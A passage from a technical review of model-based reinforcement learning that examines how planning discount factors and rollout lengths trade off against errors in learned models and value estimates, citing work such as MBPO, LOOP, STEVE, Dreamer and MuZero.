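With rewards between 0 and R_max, every value lies between 0 and 100 R_max, so no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. The bound of about 103 R_max at γ = 0.5 and n = 20 therefore holds for any policy. With 10,000 samples of each state-action pair, the bound is lowest near γ = 0.9, where it is still 95 R_max.

We can write the bound in terms of the discount horizon h = 1/(1−γ) as 100 − h + 2ch², in units of R_max, where c is the square root in the theorem. This is smallest at h = 1/(4c), which is 0.43 for n = 20. The horizon can't be shorter than one step, so γ = 0 minimises the bound at this sample size. The minimising γ rises above 0 only when n passes about 109, and it reaches 0.99 at about 1.1 million samples per pair.

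Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the bound for the same kind of problem and also found a minimum at an intermediate γ only within a limited range of n. They report that γ = 0 is best below 50,000 samples, but this doesn't follow from the formula, which has its minimum at a γ of about 0.95 when n is 50,000.

The number of policies has surprisingly little effect on the bound. Going from one policy to 1,024 raises the square-root term by 43%, while 1/(1−γ)² grows 10,000-fold as γ goes from 0 to 0.99. Most of the rise in the bound therefore comes from larger values and recurring errors, although the growing choice of policies is the novel part of the theory.

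Theorem 2 explains why less data favours a smaller γ. It can't be used to choose γ, because for small data sets its bound guarantees nothing and isn't minimized at the best γ.

### Experiments on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities, and its average reward was a random number between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount was 0.99.

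For each problem, the researchers generated 1,000 data sets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. A trajectory was 10 random actions from a random starting state, so the agent had on average 2.5 samples of each state-action pair in the smallest data sets and 25 in the largest. It estimated rewards by averaging and transition probabilities by counting, then computed the exact best policy in this model for each of eleven planning discounts from 0 to 0.99. In these experiments, the researchers averaged the planning loss over states instead of taking the maximum.

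The loss was a U-shaped function of γ, with its minimum well below 0.99. More data reduced the loss at every γ and moved the minimum to a higher γ. Averaged over all the problems, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to a discount horizon of less than three steps, whereas the evaluation horizon was 100. The best γ also rose with the amount of data in nearly every individual problem.

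Another of their experiments shows the overfitting directly. As γ rose, the chosen policy's value in the learned model kept improving, but its value in the true environment improved and then got worse.

An agent can't find the γ with the lowest planning loss by computing that loss, because doing so requires the true environment. Jiang and colleagues suggest *cross-validation*, a standard method for tuning settings on limited data. They split the recorded steps into three parts, planned with each candidate γ in a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy under the evaluation discount in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and kept the γ with the best average score.

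Across 10,000 random problems, this method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size, whereas each fixed γ tested did badly for at least one size. The method is biased, though, because a model built from very little data has too little randomness, which can make a shortsighted policy look better than it is.

These random problems suit small discount factors because each action can move the agent to any of half the states, so after a few steps its position hardly depends on its first actions. The agent therefore loses little by ignoring the distant future. In a maze or a game of Sokoban, where one move can decide the outcome much later, the same γ could lead to very poor plans.

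### Search depth on RockSample

The researchers also tested tree search, in which the user limits depth instead of discounting. The task was RockSample, in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks without knowing at first which ones they are. The planner had an accurate simulator, but the task had far too many situations for exact planning. The planner used UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories from the current situation before each move.

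In this experiment, the sampled trajectories replace recorded data, and their maximum length, or depth, replaces γ. An intermediate depth gave the highest total reward at every number of trajectories, and the best depth increased as the planner sampled more trajectories. Jiang and colleagues tested depths of up to about 20 steps, while episodes usually lasted hundreds. They take the result as further evidence for the same principle, since they use "discount factor" and "planning horizon" interchangeably.

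But they describe no value estimate at the end of the trajectories. Without one, reducing the depth makes the planner more shortsighted, much as lowering γ does.

When an agent ends its rollouts in a value estimate, rollout depth and the discount factor have different effects. If the estimate is exact, a shorter rollout leaves the weight of distant rewards unchanged and only makes the agent rely less on its world model and more on its value network. The best rollout depth for MuZero or Dreamer depends on which of the two is less accurate, so it can't be inferred from the RockSample result. The RockSample simulator was also correct, and the errors came from sampling too few trajectories, so a deeper search did not suffer from the accumulating errors of a learned model.

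### When the errors are in the value function

A lower discount factor can help even when the agent knows the rules perfectly. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) reports an example from Tetris. The score counts removed lines equally no matter when they are removed, so the natural discount factor is 1. The agent approximated the value of a position from standard features of the board. With γ = 1 it removed about 4,000 lines per game, and with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, a horizon of six to eight steps, it removed a little over 20,000.

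Petrik and Scherrer derived a bound with the same shortsightedness term as Theorem 2, plus a term for the error from approximating the values. The second term grows with the cube of the discount horizon, so their bound is also smallest at an intermediate γ. In an example with an evaluation discount of 0.9, the best planning discount is about 0.8.

They then argue against their own explanation. The true error can grow no faster than the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the loss from shortsighted planning changes at that same rate. At γ = 0.999, the standard bound can exceed the true error by a factor of 1,000, so a smaller bound at small γ may not mean a smaller error.

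Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The board is 10 squares wide and each piece covers four, so the agent can clear at most one line per 2.5 pieces in the long run, while approximation errors enter the calculation at every step. Lowering γ therefore removes more error than reward. This explanation seems more convincing than the bound, although it assumes that the errors are spread fairly evenly over the states.

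Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower γ does to a value function learned by bootstrapping. *Regularization* is any penalty or restriction that keeps a learner from fitting noise. Write V for the estimate in the current state and V′ for the estimate in the next one. A one-step update changes V in proportion to

r + γV′ − V

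Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_eval/γ) · r + γ_eval · V′ − V − [(γ_eval − γ)/γ] · V

This is an update with the full evaluation discount, slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls V towards zero. A penalty on V² would produce the same term. Once the step size is adjusted, learning with the lower discount is therefore the same as learning with the higher one plus a penalty on large values.

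For example, let γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9, r = 1, V′ = 8 and V = 10. The ordinary update at γ = 0.9 is 1 + 7.2 − 10 = −1.8. The rearranged update is 1.1 + 7.92 − 10 − 1 = −1.98, and multiplying the step size by 0.9/0.99 makes it −1.8 too.

The penalty works through the updates, so it has less effect on states the agent rarely visits and none on states it never visits. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a low discount factor to help most when the data cover the states evenly. They tested this on random 4×4 grids by estimating the values of a fixed policy at an evaluation discount of 0.99. A lower discount factor gave much better estimates when data were scarce, and it helped more when the data were spread evenly, as predicted. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between regions of the grid, so that a short trajectory represented the whole grid poorly.

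An ordinary penalty on the size of the value function's parameters did about as well on these grids as a smaller discount factor. The two methods gave different results in some of the tests with function approximation, such as neural networks.

The equivalence doesn't involve a world model at all, and it extends to updates over several steps. It is thus relevant to the value networks of MuZero and Dreamer even if their world models are accurate. It also suggests that a low γ is only one way to get the benefit. A direct penalty on values can reduce noise while leaving the discount, and with it the weight of distant rewards, where it was. (The penalty still shrinks the values, so distant rewards don't come through entirely unharmed.)

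### When a short horizon costs little

How much an agent loses by being shortsighted depends on the problem. In 2016, Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied this loss for exact models, where overfitting plays no part. One of their bounds uses two properties of the problem:

- the *value variation*, the largest difference between the values of two states under the best policy for the planning discount;
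- the *action variation*, which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state.

If actions have no influence on the next state, the bound is zero, and the agent can safely use γ = 0. This is roughly the case for a shop that recommends products to a series of unrelated visitors.

With an evaluation discount of 0.99 and a planning discount of 0.5, as before, state values under the planning discount can differ by at most 2 R_max. If they differ by that much and actions fully control the next state, the bound is 98 R_max, the same as the loss from shortsightedness in Theorem 2. If state values differ by only 0.2 R_max, the bound falls to 9.8 R_max. Limited control lowers the bound less, and even when a change of action can shift only 1% of the probability to other states, the bound is still half as large as with full control.

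*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends this work to learned models. It splits the planning loss into a *bias*, the loss from using a low γ in an exact model, and a *variance*, the further loss from planning in the learned one. Both parts of its bound shrink when the value variation is small. The bound is tighter than Theorem 2 when the model is fairly accurate or γ is close to 1, but it too depends on properties of the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

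They also use the *Blackwell discount factor*, the point beyond which raising γ no longer changes the best policy. Every problem with finitely many states and actions has one. If that factor is 0.8, an agent with an exact model acts just as well planning with γ = 0.8 as with γ = 0.99.

Lefebvre and Durand's main claim is that agents don't need to plan as far ahead when they observe less of the state. They generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The typical Blackwell discount and the loss from a small γ both fell as the number of observations fell, and γ = 0 was enough when there was only one observation.

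Merging states contributes to this result. Each merged problem treats the hidden states behind an observation as equally likely at every step, whatever the agent did before. This removes many of the delayed effects that make planning ahead worthwhile. A person in a dark room can't see whether a door is unlocked, but unlocking it still matters ten steps later. An agent with memory, such as Dreamer, could keep track of the door and would need a longer horizon than the merged problem requires.

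### Other ways to restrain the planner

If a low γ helps by limiting which policies the planner can choose, other limits should help too. Arumugam and colleagues first repeated Jiang and colleagues' experiment and found the same U-shape. They also estimated how many policies can be optimal at each γ and found that the number rises gradually with γ. Whether it did had been an open question, and a sudden jump would have made γ a poor tool for controlling overfitting.

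The next experiment kept the discount at 0.99 and had the agent plan as if it would take a random action with probability ε at every step. Such a planner can't rely on a long, exact sequence of moves that works only because of an error in the model. The best ε was again intermediate, and it fell as the data grew. The curves for ε looked almost like a mirror image of those for γ.

Arumugam and colleagues suspect that random actions also shorten the horizon, because they make distant states harder to predict. Their bound supports this. The most an agent can lose by planning with random actions is, up to a factor of γ, the same as the loss from shortsightedness with a discount of γ(1−ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this discount would be about 0.89.

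In their third test, on Lunar Lander, they limited the size of the policy network. They recorded 40,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, trained a neural network to predict the next state, and then trained policy networks of different sizes in this model. Scores in the model kept rising with the size of the policy network, but scores in the real task fell once it had more than about 250 hidden units.

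The data set was large, with up to eight million recorded steps, but the model was a small network that couldn't reproduce the task exactly, and a powerful policy learned to exploit its mistakes. Overfitting to a model is therefore a risk with large data sets too, if the model has systematic errors.

### Longer horizons from shared experience

If the best γ depends on how accurate the model is, an agent should be able to raise γ as it learns. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks. The tasks share the same states, actions and rewards but differ slightly in their transition probabilities, and the agent gets only a few samples in each.

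The method estimates the probabilities for a new task as a weighted average of the new samples and the mean of all earlier tasks. The earlier tasks get more weight when they are more alike and when there are fewer new samples. One version of the algorithm is given the similarity between tasks in advance, and another estimates it as it runs.

The main experiment had 15 tasks, each with 10 states and two actions, and the agent got five samples of each state-action pair per task. The best planning discount γ rose from below 0.5 at first to above 0.7 by the end, although the agent had no more data about the latest task than about the first. When the tasks were less alike, earlier experience helped little and the best γ stayed at about 0.5.

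Khetarpal and colleagues also tried to set γ automatically. Minimising their version of the bound gives a simple formula for γ, but the formula can give 0 when data are scarce. They therefore added a constant of 0.25 to 0.5, chosen from the experimental results, and used the formula only to decide how fast γ should rise. With this correction, the schedule did far better than a constant γ of 0.99 and about as well as the best fixed γ chosen in hindsight. They warn that the bound may not have the same shape as the true loss, and the calculation for Theorem 2 supports this.

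### From tables to neural networks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with at most a few dozen states, where the agent stores a separate number for each entry in a table. MuZero and Dreamer differ from that setting in ways that matter for both the theory and the size of the effect.

Theorem 2 requires several samples of every action in every state. An Atari agent hardly ever sees the same screen twice, so its model has to generalise from similar ones. The number of possible policies also grows exponentially with the number of states. With a million states, two actions and 20 samples of each state-action pair, the bound at γ = 0.5 can exceed 1,000 R_max, which is ten times the largest possible loss.

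The errors also differ in kind. In a table, they are random and shrink as the counts grow. A neural network can make the same error across thousands of similar states, and more data of the same sort may not fix it, as in Lunar Lander. But MuZero and Dreamer keep collecting data with their current policy, so if the planner exploits an error in the model, the agent visits the states involved and collects data that reveal the error. The agents in the random problems had to plan with the data they were given.

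Some experiments with neural networks do show a benefit from lower discount factors. Lefebvre and Durand trained PPO, an algorithm without a world model, to balance a pole on a cart. They used five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and added three levels of noise to the agent's sensors, training 10 agents for each combination. Without noise, the highest discount factor worked best. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset. On a standard benchmark of such tasks, the choice of γ made a large difference when data were scarce. It also did so with plentiful data if the algorithm had no other safeguard against overestimating the value of actions missing from the dataset.

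These results make it plausible that the general principle carries over, but the specific discount values clearly do not. The best discount in the random problems gave a horizon of under three steps, while MuZero and DreamerV3 do well with a horizon of 333. These two agents have far more data, and actions in the games they play have much longer-lasting consequences.

The closest thing to a direct test is DreamerV2's higher score in *Montezuma's Revenge* with γ = 0.99. Hafner and colleagues suspected that the lower discount factor stabilised the critic. If it did, Amit and colleagues' penalty on large values could be one mechanism. However, a less accurate world model would also favour a lower γ, and Dreamer uses the same discount factor for simulated rewards and the critic. One could separate the two explanations by lowering γ while training the critic only on real rewards, and checking whether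 the benefit disappears.

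## How long a rollout should be when the model is inaccurate

Besides lowering its planning discount, an agent can limit the damage from model error by simulating fewer steps and relying on its value estimate sooner. The best number of steps depends on how fast the model's errors grow and how inaccurate the value estimate is.

### How errors build up

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one's mistake and adds its own, which researchers call *compounding error*.

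How fast the error grows depends on the environment as well as the model. Suppose a model mispredicts an object's position by 0.01 at every step. Each of these errors shrinks over later steps if the object is a ball settling in a bowl, but grows if it is a pole tipping over.

| What the environment does to an existing gap | Error after 15 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% a step | 0.08 | 0.10 |
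| Leaves it unchanged | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Enlarges it by 10% a step | 0.32 | 11.6 |

The model's one-step accuracy is the same in all three rows, so you could not distinguish the cases by testing single predictions. The error can grow even faster if the wrong states lie outside the training data, where the model's next predictions are less accurate.

If a model predicts the right next state 99% of the time, it has an 86% chance of getting every step right in a 15-step rollout and a 13% chance in a 200-step rollout. The chance of at least one error by step t is at most t%.

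In 2019, Janner, Fu and colleagues illustrated the problem in *When to Trust Your Model* with a simulated one-legged hopper. They recorded 450 steps of hopping and fed the same actions into a learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further and further apart, and the regular rise and fall of the hops faded.

### A bound that contains both errors

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, studied an agent that searches for the best sequence of H actions in a learned model and adds a value estimate at the end. They proved a limit on how much return this agent can lose compared with the best policy:

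loss ≤ [2 / (1 − γ^H)] · [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H · ε_v ]

C = R_max · ε_m · (sum of t · γ^t for t = 0 to H−1) + γ^H · H · ε_m · V_max

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε_v is the value error, the largest gap in any state between the value estimate and the value under the best policy.
- ε_m is the model error, measured as the *total variation distance*. At 0.01, the model and the environment disagree about at most 1% of the probability of the next state.
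- ε_p is the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan in the model.
- R_max is the largest reward and V_max the largest value estimate. Neither rewards nor estimates can be negative.

C is the loss due to model error. The probability that the rollout has gone wrong by step t is at most t · ε_m, so the predicted reward at that step can be off by up to R_max · t · ε_m on average. The last part of C comes from applying the same reasoning to the value estimate that the agent uses after H predicted steps. The factor of 2 appears because the agent can overrate the plan it picks and underrate the best one. Dividing by 1 − γ^H adds the losses from all later plans, since the agent makes a new plan every H steps.

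With an exact model and a perfect search, only the value error remains. At γ = 0.997, the bound is then 665 · ε_v for a one-step rollout and 43 · ε_v for a 15-step rollout. This fifteenfold reduction seems to contradict the earlier finding that 15 steps of discounting shrink a fixed value error by only 4.4%.

This is because the proof assumes the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again, so it relies on the value estimate only once every 15 steps. MuZero and the agent that Sikchi and colleagues built both replan after each action. For such agents, each extra step of exact lookahead only multiplies the worst value error by γ. The bound for 15 steps is then 637 · ε_v, about 4% below the one-step figure.

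### The best depth according to the bound

If every step can pay R_max, values can reach R_max/(1−γ). Setting V_max to this figure simplifies the bound to

loss ≤ 2γ · R_max · ε_m / (1−γ)² + (ε_p + 2γ^H · ε_v) / (1 − γ^H)

The model-error term in the bound no longer depends on the rollout length H, and the rest of the bound shrinks as H grows. Taken literally, this means rollouts should be endless, however bad the model is. A short rollout contains fewer mistakes, but the agent makes more plans, and each plan still ends in a predicted state. If that state is wrong, the error in its estimated value can be as large as the sum of all the rewards that the estimate replaces.

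The bound gives a finite best depth when value estimates stay below that ceiling, as they do when rewards are rare. The table uses γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, V_max = 10, a value error of 1 and a perfect search.

| Model error ε_m | Best rollout depth | Bound at that depth | Bound at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 197 | 1.7 | 198 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 9.1 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 44 | 218 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 272 | 396 |

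In the lower rows, a tenfold increase in model error cuts the best depth to about a third. The best depth depends only on the ratio of model error to value error, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. An agent with a poor model may therefore still benefit from long rollouts if its value estimate is worse.

These depths are not a practical guide. The bounds of 44 and 272 guarantee nothing, because true values in this example are at most 11 and no policy can lose more than that. The bound also assumes that the search error ε_p is the same at every depth, although longer action sequences are usually harder to search.

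### Planning three steps ahead

Sikchi and colleagues tested their method, LOOP, with a rollout depth of only three steps. The critic came from *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a critic without a world model. LOOP planned each action with the model and the critic, then trained on the resulting experience.

On three locomotion tasks and two manipulation tasks, LOOP learned from much less experience than SAC alone. Two other planners also looked three steps ahead but did poorly. One had no value estimate, and the other was a version of LOOP whose critic estimated the value of the older behaviour in the stored data. The quality of the value estimate therefore made a large difference.

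The result was similar for a simulated radio-controlled car that had to drive around a circle at a set speed. LOOP learned to drift, but planners without a value estimate did not. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this difference to the need to reason beyond the end of the rollout.

In another set of tests, the agents learned from fixed datasets and could not collect more experience. For each of the 24 pairings of 12 datasets with two underlying algorithms, the researchers tried depths of 2, 4 and 10 together with several other settings. The best combination used a depth of 2 in 14 cases, 4 in nine and 10 in one.

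Planning raised the normalised scores by an average of 16% over the CRR algorithm and 29% over the PLAS algorithm. The PLAS average depends heavily on one dataset, recorded from random behaviour, on which the score rose by 218%, from 0.89 to 2.83. Both of those scores are very low. Without this dataset, the average gain over PLAS is 12%.

These offline tests also show that planning can make a policy perform worse. On a dataset of medium-quality hopping, the CRR policy alone scored 65.7. Planning with actions close to the policy's raised the score to 85.8, but a planner with more freedom to search scored 15.0. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the freer planner chose actions that led to states outside the data, where the critic overestimates values. Hamrick and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they made MuZero ignore its policy prior. The safe depth therefore depends partly on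 how freely the planner searches.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' method, *model-based policy optimization* (MBPO), uses rollouts to create training data and does not plan before acting. For every real step, the agent

1. picks 400 states from its stored experience,
2. simulates k steps from each, with the current policy choosing the actions,
3. stores the simulated steps, and
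4. updates the policy and critic 20 to 40 times on the simulated data, using SAC.

The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks, and the agent picks one at random for each prediction.

Starting from stored states lets the agent practise late parts of a task without simulating the parts before them. Episodes in the test tasks last up to 1,000 steps, and earlier methods that simulated from the start of the episode often used shortened versions of these tasks because the model errors grew too large.

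The length k differs from the rollout depth H in the earlier formulas. MBPO splits each rollout into single steps and trains the critic on each one with the target r + γV(s′), so a 15-step rollout gives 15 one-step targets instead of one target with 15 rewards. Raising k changes which states the agent trains on, but each target still contains only one predicted reward.

### What the MBPO bound recommends

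Janner and colleagues derived a bound to find the best k. It has to balance two problems:

- The stored states come from older policies, so they may differ from the states the current policy would reach. ε_π measures how far the policies differ in their choice of actions. Longer rollouts reduce this problem, because the current policy has more time to reach its own typical states.
- Longer rollouts contain more model error, ε_m.

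After collecting terms, their bound reads

true return ≥ simulated return − [2R_max/(1−γ)] · [ γ^k · ε_π/(1−γ) + k · ε_m ]

The simulated return is the return from following the old policy in the real environment and then the current policy in the model for k steps. One more simulated step reduces the first term in the second bracket by γ^k · ε_π and increases the second term by ε_m. Lengthening the rollout therefore helps as long as γ^k · ε_π is larger than ε_m.

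With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best lengths are:

| Model error ε_m | Best length k |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 0 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 230 |

The best rollout length is very sensitive to the model error ε_m. It is between 1 and 15 steps only when ε_m is between 86% and 100% of ε_π.

This form of the bound requires knowing the model's error on the states the current policy visits. An agent normally knows only the error on its stored data, so Janner and colleagues first derived a version that assumes the worst about new states. There, each extra step adds at least 2ε_π to the bound's error terms and removes at most ε_π from them, so the best choice is always k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

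"When to Trust Your Model" then measured model error in practice. It trained a model on data from one policy and tested it on policies increasingly different from that one. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This suggested that the worst-case assumption was too pessimistic and gave a reason to use short rollouts.

### Testing the length of MBPO's rollouts

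On the hopper task, Janner and colleagues compared several lengths:

- Raising k from 1 to 15 during training worked best.
- Keeping k at 1 retained much of the benefit.
- With k = 200, the model was still fairly accurate, but the agent did worse than with shorter rollouts.
- With k = 500, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

"When to Trust Your Model" also tested SAC with as many updates per real step as MBPO but no simulated data. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual, so extra training alone doesn't explain MBPO's advantage.

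For its full comparison, "When to Trust Your Model" uses a separate schedule for the rollout length k on each task. It keeps k at 1 for the inverted pendulum, the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker, and raises it from 1 to 25 for the ant and the humanoid. On the ant task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. Lengthening rollouts during training is consistent with the bound, because a model usually becomes more accurate as data accumulate.

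The hopper policy's returns in the model closely tracked its returns in the real environment, so it had apparently not learned to exploit model errors. Janner and colleagues think short rollouts give the policy little opportunity to do so.

One-step rollouts did not make MBPO shortsighted, because the critic estimated the rewards after that step. Janner and colleagues don't list a value for γ, so we can't tell from their results how far k was from the discount horizon. Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025), in *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, later tested a close equivalent of MBPO with γ = 0.995, which gives a discount horizon of 200 steps. Its critic learned from one-step targets. If rewards are steady, the critic's own estimate makes up 99.5% of each target.

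### Letting the depth vary with the state

Some methods use the model to improve the critic's targets for real experience. In *model-based value expansion*, which Feinberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, the agent takes a recorded step from s to s′ and simulates H steps from s′ with its current policy. The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted simulated rewards and a discounted value estimate for the final state. With H = 0, this is the usual one-step target.

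Janner and colleagues added value expansion to SAC and found that H = 1 was already surprisingly effective. But the best H differs between tasks, so a user has to tune it. It can also differ within a task. For example, a robot arm may be easy to predict while it moves through empty space and hard to predict when it touches something.

A method called STEVE, also from 2018, chooses the rollout length during training. It computes estimates with several models at several rollout lengths, and favours the lengths at which the estimates vary least. If three models give estimates of 9.9, 10 and 10.1 after one step but 6, 10 and 14 after five, STEVE relies mainly on the one-step rollout. Disagreement is an imperfect sign of error, though, because models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

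Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured the error directly. They proved that the error of an H-step target is at most

K · (sum of γ^(t+1) · W(s_t) for t = 0 to H−1)

W(s_t) is the average one-step model error in the state reached after t real steps. When the model predicts a single next state, this is the distance between that prediction and the actual next state. K, which is usually unknown, is the most that the estimated value can change per unit of distance between states. The value estimate's own error doesn't appear, because the theorem compares the learned model with the true one using the same value estimate for both.

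The sum looks like a discounted return with model errors in place of rewards, so an agent can learn it by bootstrapping. For each recorded step, the agent measures the model's error and updates its estimate of the total error over the next h steps, E(s, h), towards

W(s) + γ · E(s′, h−1)

This needs no extra real experience. The agent then mixes the targets for all depths from 0 to a maximum, giving depth h a weight proportional to e^(−E(s, h)/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the agent favors depths with lower error.

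Suppose the maximum depth is 5, τ = 0.5, and an agent is three steps from the door of a room. Predictions are exact before the door, and each prediction inside the room has an error of 1. Ignoring discounting, E is 0 for depths up to 3, 1 for depth 4 and 2 for depth 5, so the average depth is 1.6 steps. Once the agent is inside the room, E equals h and the average falls to 0.16 steps, so the agent hardly uses the model.

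Xiao and colleagues tested adaptive rollout length in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Value expansion with a fixed depth diverged. The adaptive method used longer rollouts where the model was right, and it learned better than both the fixed-depth method and an agent without a model. The test favours the adaptive method, because a real model's errors rarely have such clear borders.

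The weights also don't depend on how accurate the value estimate is. With a perfect model, all depths get equal weight, so the average depth is half the maximum even when the value estimate is very poor and longer rollouts would help. The bound from Sikchi and colleagues suggests that an ideal rule would compare the model's error with the value estimate's error.

MACURA, a method from 2024, adjusts the length of MBPO's rollouts during training. Kubo and colleagues describe it as the previous state of the art on a common set of simulated robot tasks.

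### Two rollout lengths for two purposes

Kubo and colleagues argue that no single length suits every purpose of a rollout. Their agent first runs a long *distribution rollout* of 20 steps from a stored state to produce states that the current policy would visit, which is also the purpose of rollouts in MBPO. The agent then runs a short *training rollout* of five steps from these states. This second rollout ends in a value estimate and provides the targets for the critic and the policy.

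The best training rollout is shorter than the best distribution rollout because the agent trains its policy on it as in DreamerV1, by backpropagating gradients through the model. Over many steps, these gradients become noisy and can produce extremely large policy updates. Distribution rollouts avoid this problem because the agent uses them only to collect states.

The five-step training rollouts still contain compounding error from the distribution rollouts. A training rollout can start from a state that is already 20 predictions away from a real one, so its last state can be 25 predictions away.

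With γ = 0.995 and steady rewards, the critic accounts for 97.5% of the five-step return. Kubo and colleagues clip the critic's estimates to limit errors in its targets. The lower and upper limits are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards in the training rollouts, each multiplied by 1/(1−γ) = 200. This prevents impossible values, but an estimate within the limits can still be far wrong.

The researchers tested the two rollouts separately on ten control tasks, with eight training runs for each version. The full method learned faster than a version without distribution rollouts and a version without training rollouts. They then varied one length at a time and compared the returns after 500,000 real steps:

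- For distribution rollouts, they tried 0, 10, 20 and 40 steps. Fairly long rollouts, such as 20 steps, helped compared with none.
- For training rollouts, they tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps. Five was a good compromise, since shorter rollouts made learning slower and longer ones could make it unstable.

Another experiment tested whether distribution rollouts improve the critic. Kubo and colleagues trained agents on five tasks for 100,000 steps, froze the model and policy, and trained critics from scratch. They took the true value of each of 256 state-action pairs to be the average return of 2,048 real rollouts. On three of the tasks, critics trained with distribution rollouts had clearly smaller errors, especially early in training. Simulated states can thus improve value estimates even when the model is imperfect.

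The method also saved computation. Training for 500,000 steps took 3.3 to 5.2 hours on five robot tasks, compared with 33 to 104 hours for MACURA, and the new method learned at least as much from the same amount of experience. It was faster mainly because it made fewer updates. On the humanoid task, it made one update per real step, compared with 20 for MACURA.

Kubo and colleagues also compared their agent with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which uses model-predictive control with a learned model, on 18 other control tasks. Halfway through training, their agent scored significantly higher than DreamerV3, and its scores varied less between runs than TD-MPC2's. These agents differ in many ways besides rollout length, so the scores don't show that using two rollout lengths is better than using one. The tests that removed one type of rollout are better evidence because the versions compared shared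 the same model and most other settings.

In Orsula's air hockey experiment, DreamerV3, which trains its actor without backpropagating through the model, did best with 50-step rollouts, the longest tested. Five steps is therefore not a general optimum for training rollouts.

### The best depth at a fixed discount

Janner, Sikchi, Kubo and their colleagues compared rollout lengths by the agent's return, without varying the discount factor γ. Their results show which length helped an agent learn at one value of γ, but the best length may change with γ.

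If the model error is half the policy difference, the MBPO bound predicts that the best rollout length k grows in proportion to the discount horizon, from 69 at γ = 0.99 to 231 at γ = 0.997. It grows because the mismatch between old and new states affects more future rewards at a higher γ. The prediction is doubtful, since the same formula gives much longer rollouts than the ones that worked best on the hopper.

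A higher return also doesn't mean that the agent responds to more distant rewards. Kubo and colleagues tested training rollouts of one to nine steps. At every length, an exact critic would give a reward 100 steps away a weight of 0.61. Changing the length affected how quickly and steadily the agent learned.

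## What limits how far ahead the agent's choices are shaped

How far ahead an agent looks is how delayed a reward can be and still change its choice of action. In DreamerV3, neither the rollout depth of 15 steps nor the discount horizon of 333 steps measures this distance. It depends on the discount factor, the critic's errors, the agent's memory and the outcomes the agent encountered in training.

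### Does an agent that simulates 15 steps care about only 15 steps?

Written out in full, the argument for this claim is:

1. The agent chooses actions by comparing the scores of simulated futures.
2. Each simulated future contains the rewards with delays of 0 to 14.
3. The score depends on nothing except those rewards.
4. Therefore a reward with a delay of 15 or more can't change the choice.

The argument is valid, and its premises are true for some agents. PlaNet, for instance, counts only the rewards inside its planned sequence, and it failed at the pendulum task, where the reward comes late.

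The third premise does not hold for MuZero and Dreamer, because they add a value estimate at the end of each rollout. A reward hundreds of steps beyond the rollout can give two end states different values, and that difference can determine which action the agent chooses.

The agent predicts only 15 steps ahead and estimates the rest. This estimate enters the score with nearly full weight, so it can change the action as easily as a predicted reward can.

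The first premise is also doubtful for Dreamer, which compares simulated futures only during training.

Even for an agent without a value estimate, the argument applies only to what shapes its choices. It may still collect a reward 200 steps away if nearer rewards happen to lead there, as the rewards for wood and stone lead towards the diamond in Minecraft.

### Does a discount horizon of 333 mean looking 333 steps ahead?

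This inference needs two assumptions: that rewards beyond 333 steps don't count, and that rewards within 333 steps do. Both are false.

Rewards beyond the discount horizon keep some weight, so a large one can decide the choice from much further away. An exact agent prefers a later reward of size R to an immediate reward of size r as long as the delay is shorter than

ln(R/r) / (−ln γ)

At γ = 0.997, the agent prefers a reward 100 times as large as the immediate one if it arrives within 1,532 steps. The discount horizon is roughly the limit for a reward 2.7 times as large. The cut-off therefore depends on how large the delayed reward is relative to the immediate one.

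The discount factor gives rewards within 333 steps a weight in the objective, but the agent still has to learn that they exist. A reward 20 steps away has a weight of 94%, yet it has no influence on the agent's choice if the rollout stops at 15 steps and the critic still outputs zero everywhere. For rewards of a given size, the discount factor sets the longest delay that can matter, and other factors, such as the rollout length and the critic's estimates, determine how close the agent gets to that limit.

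### When value error hides a distant reward

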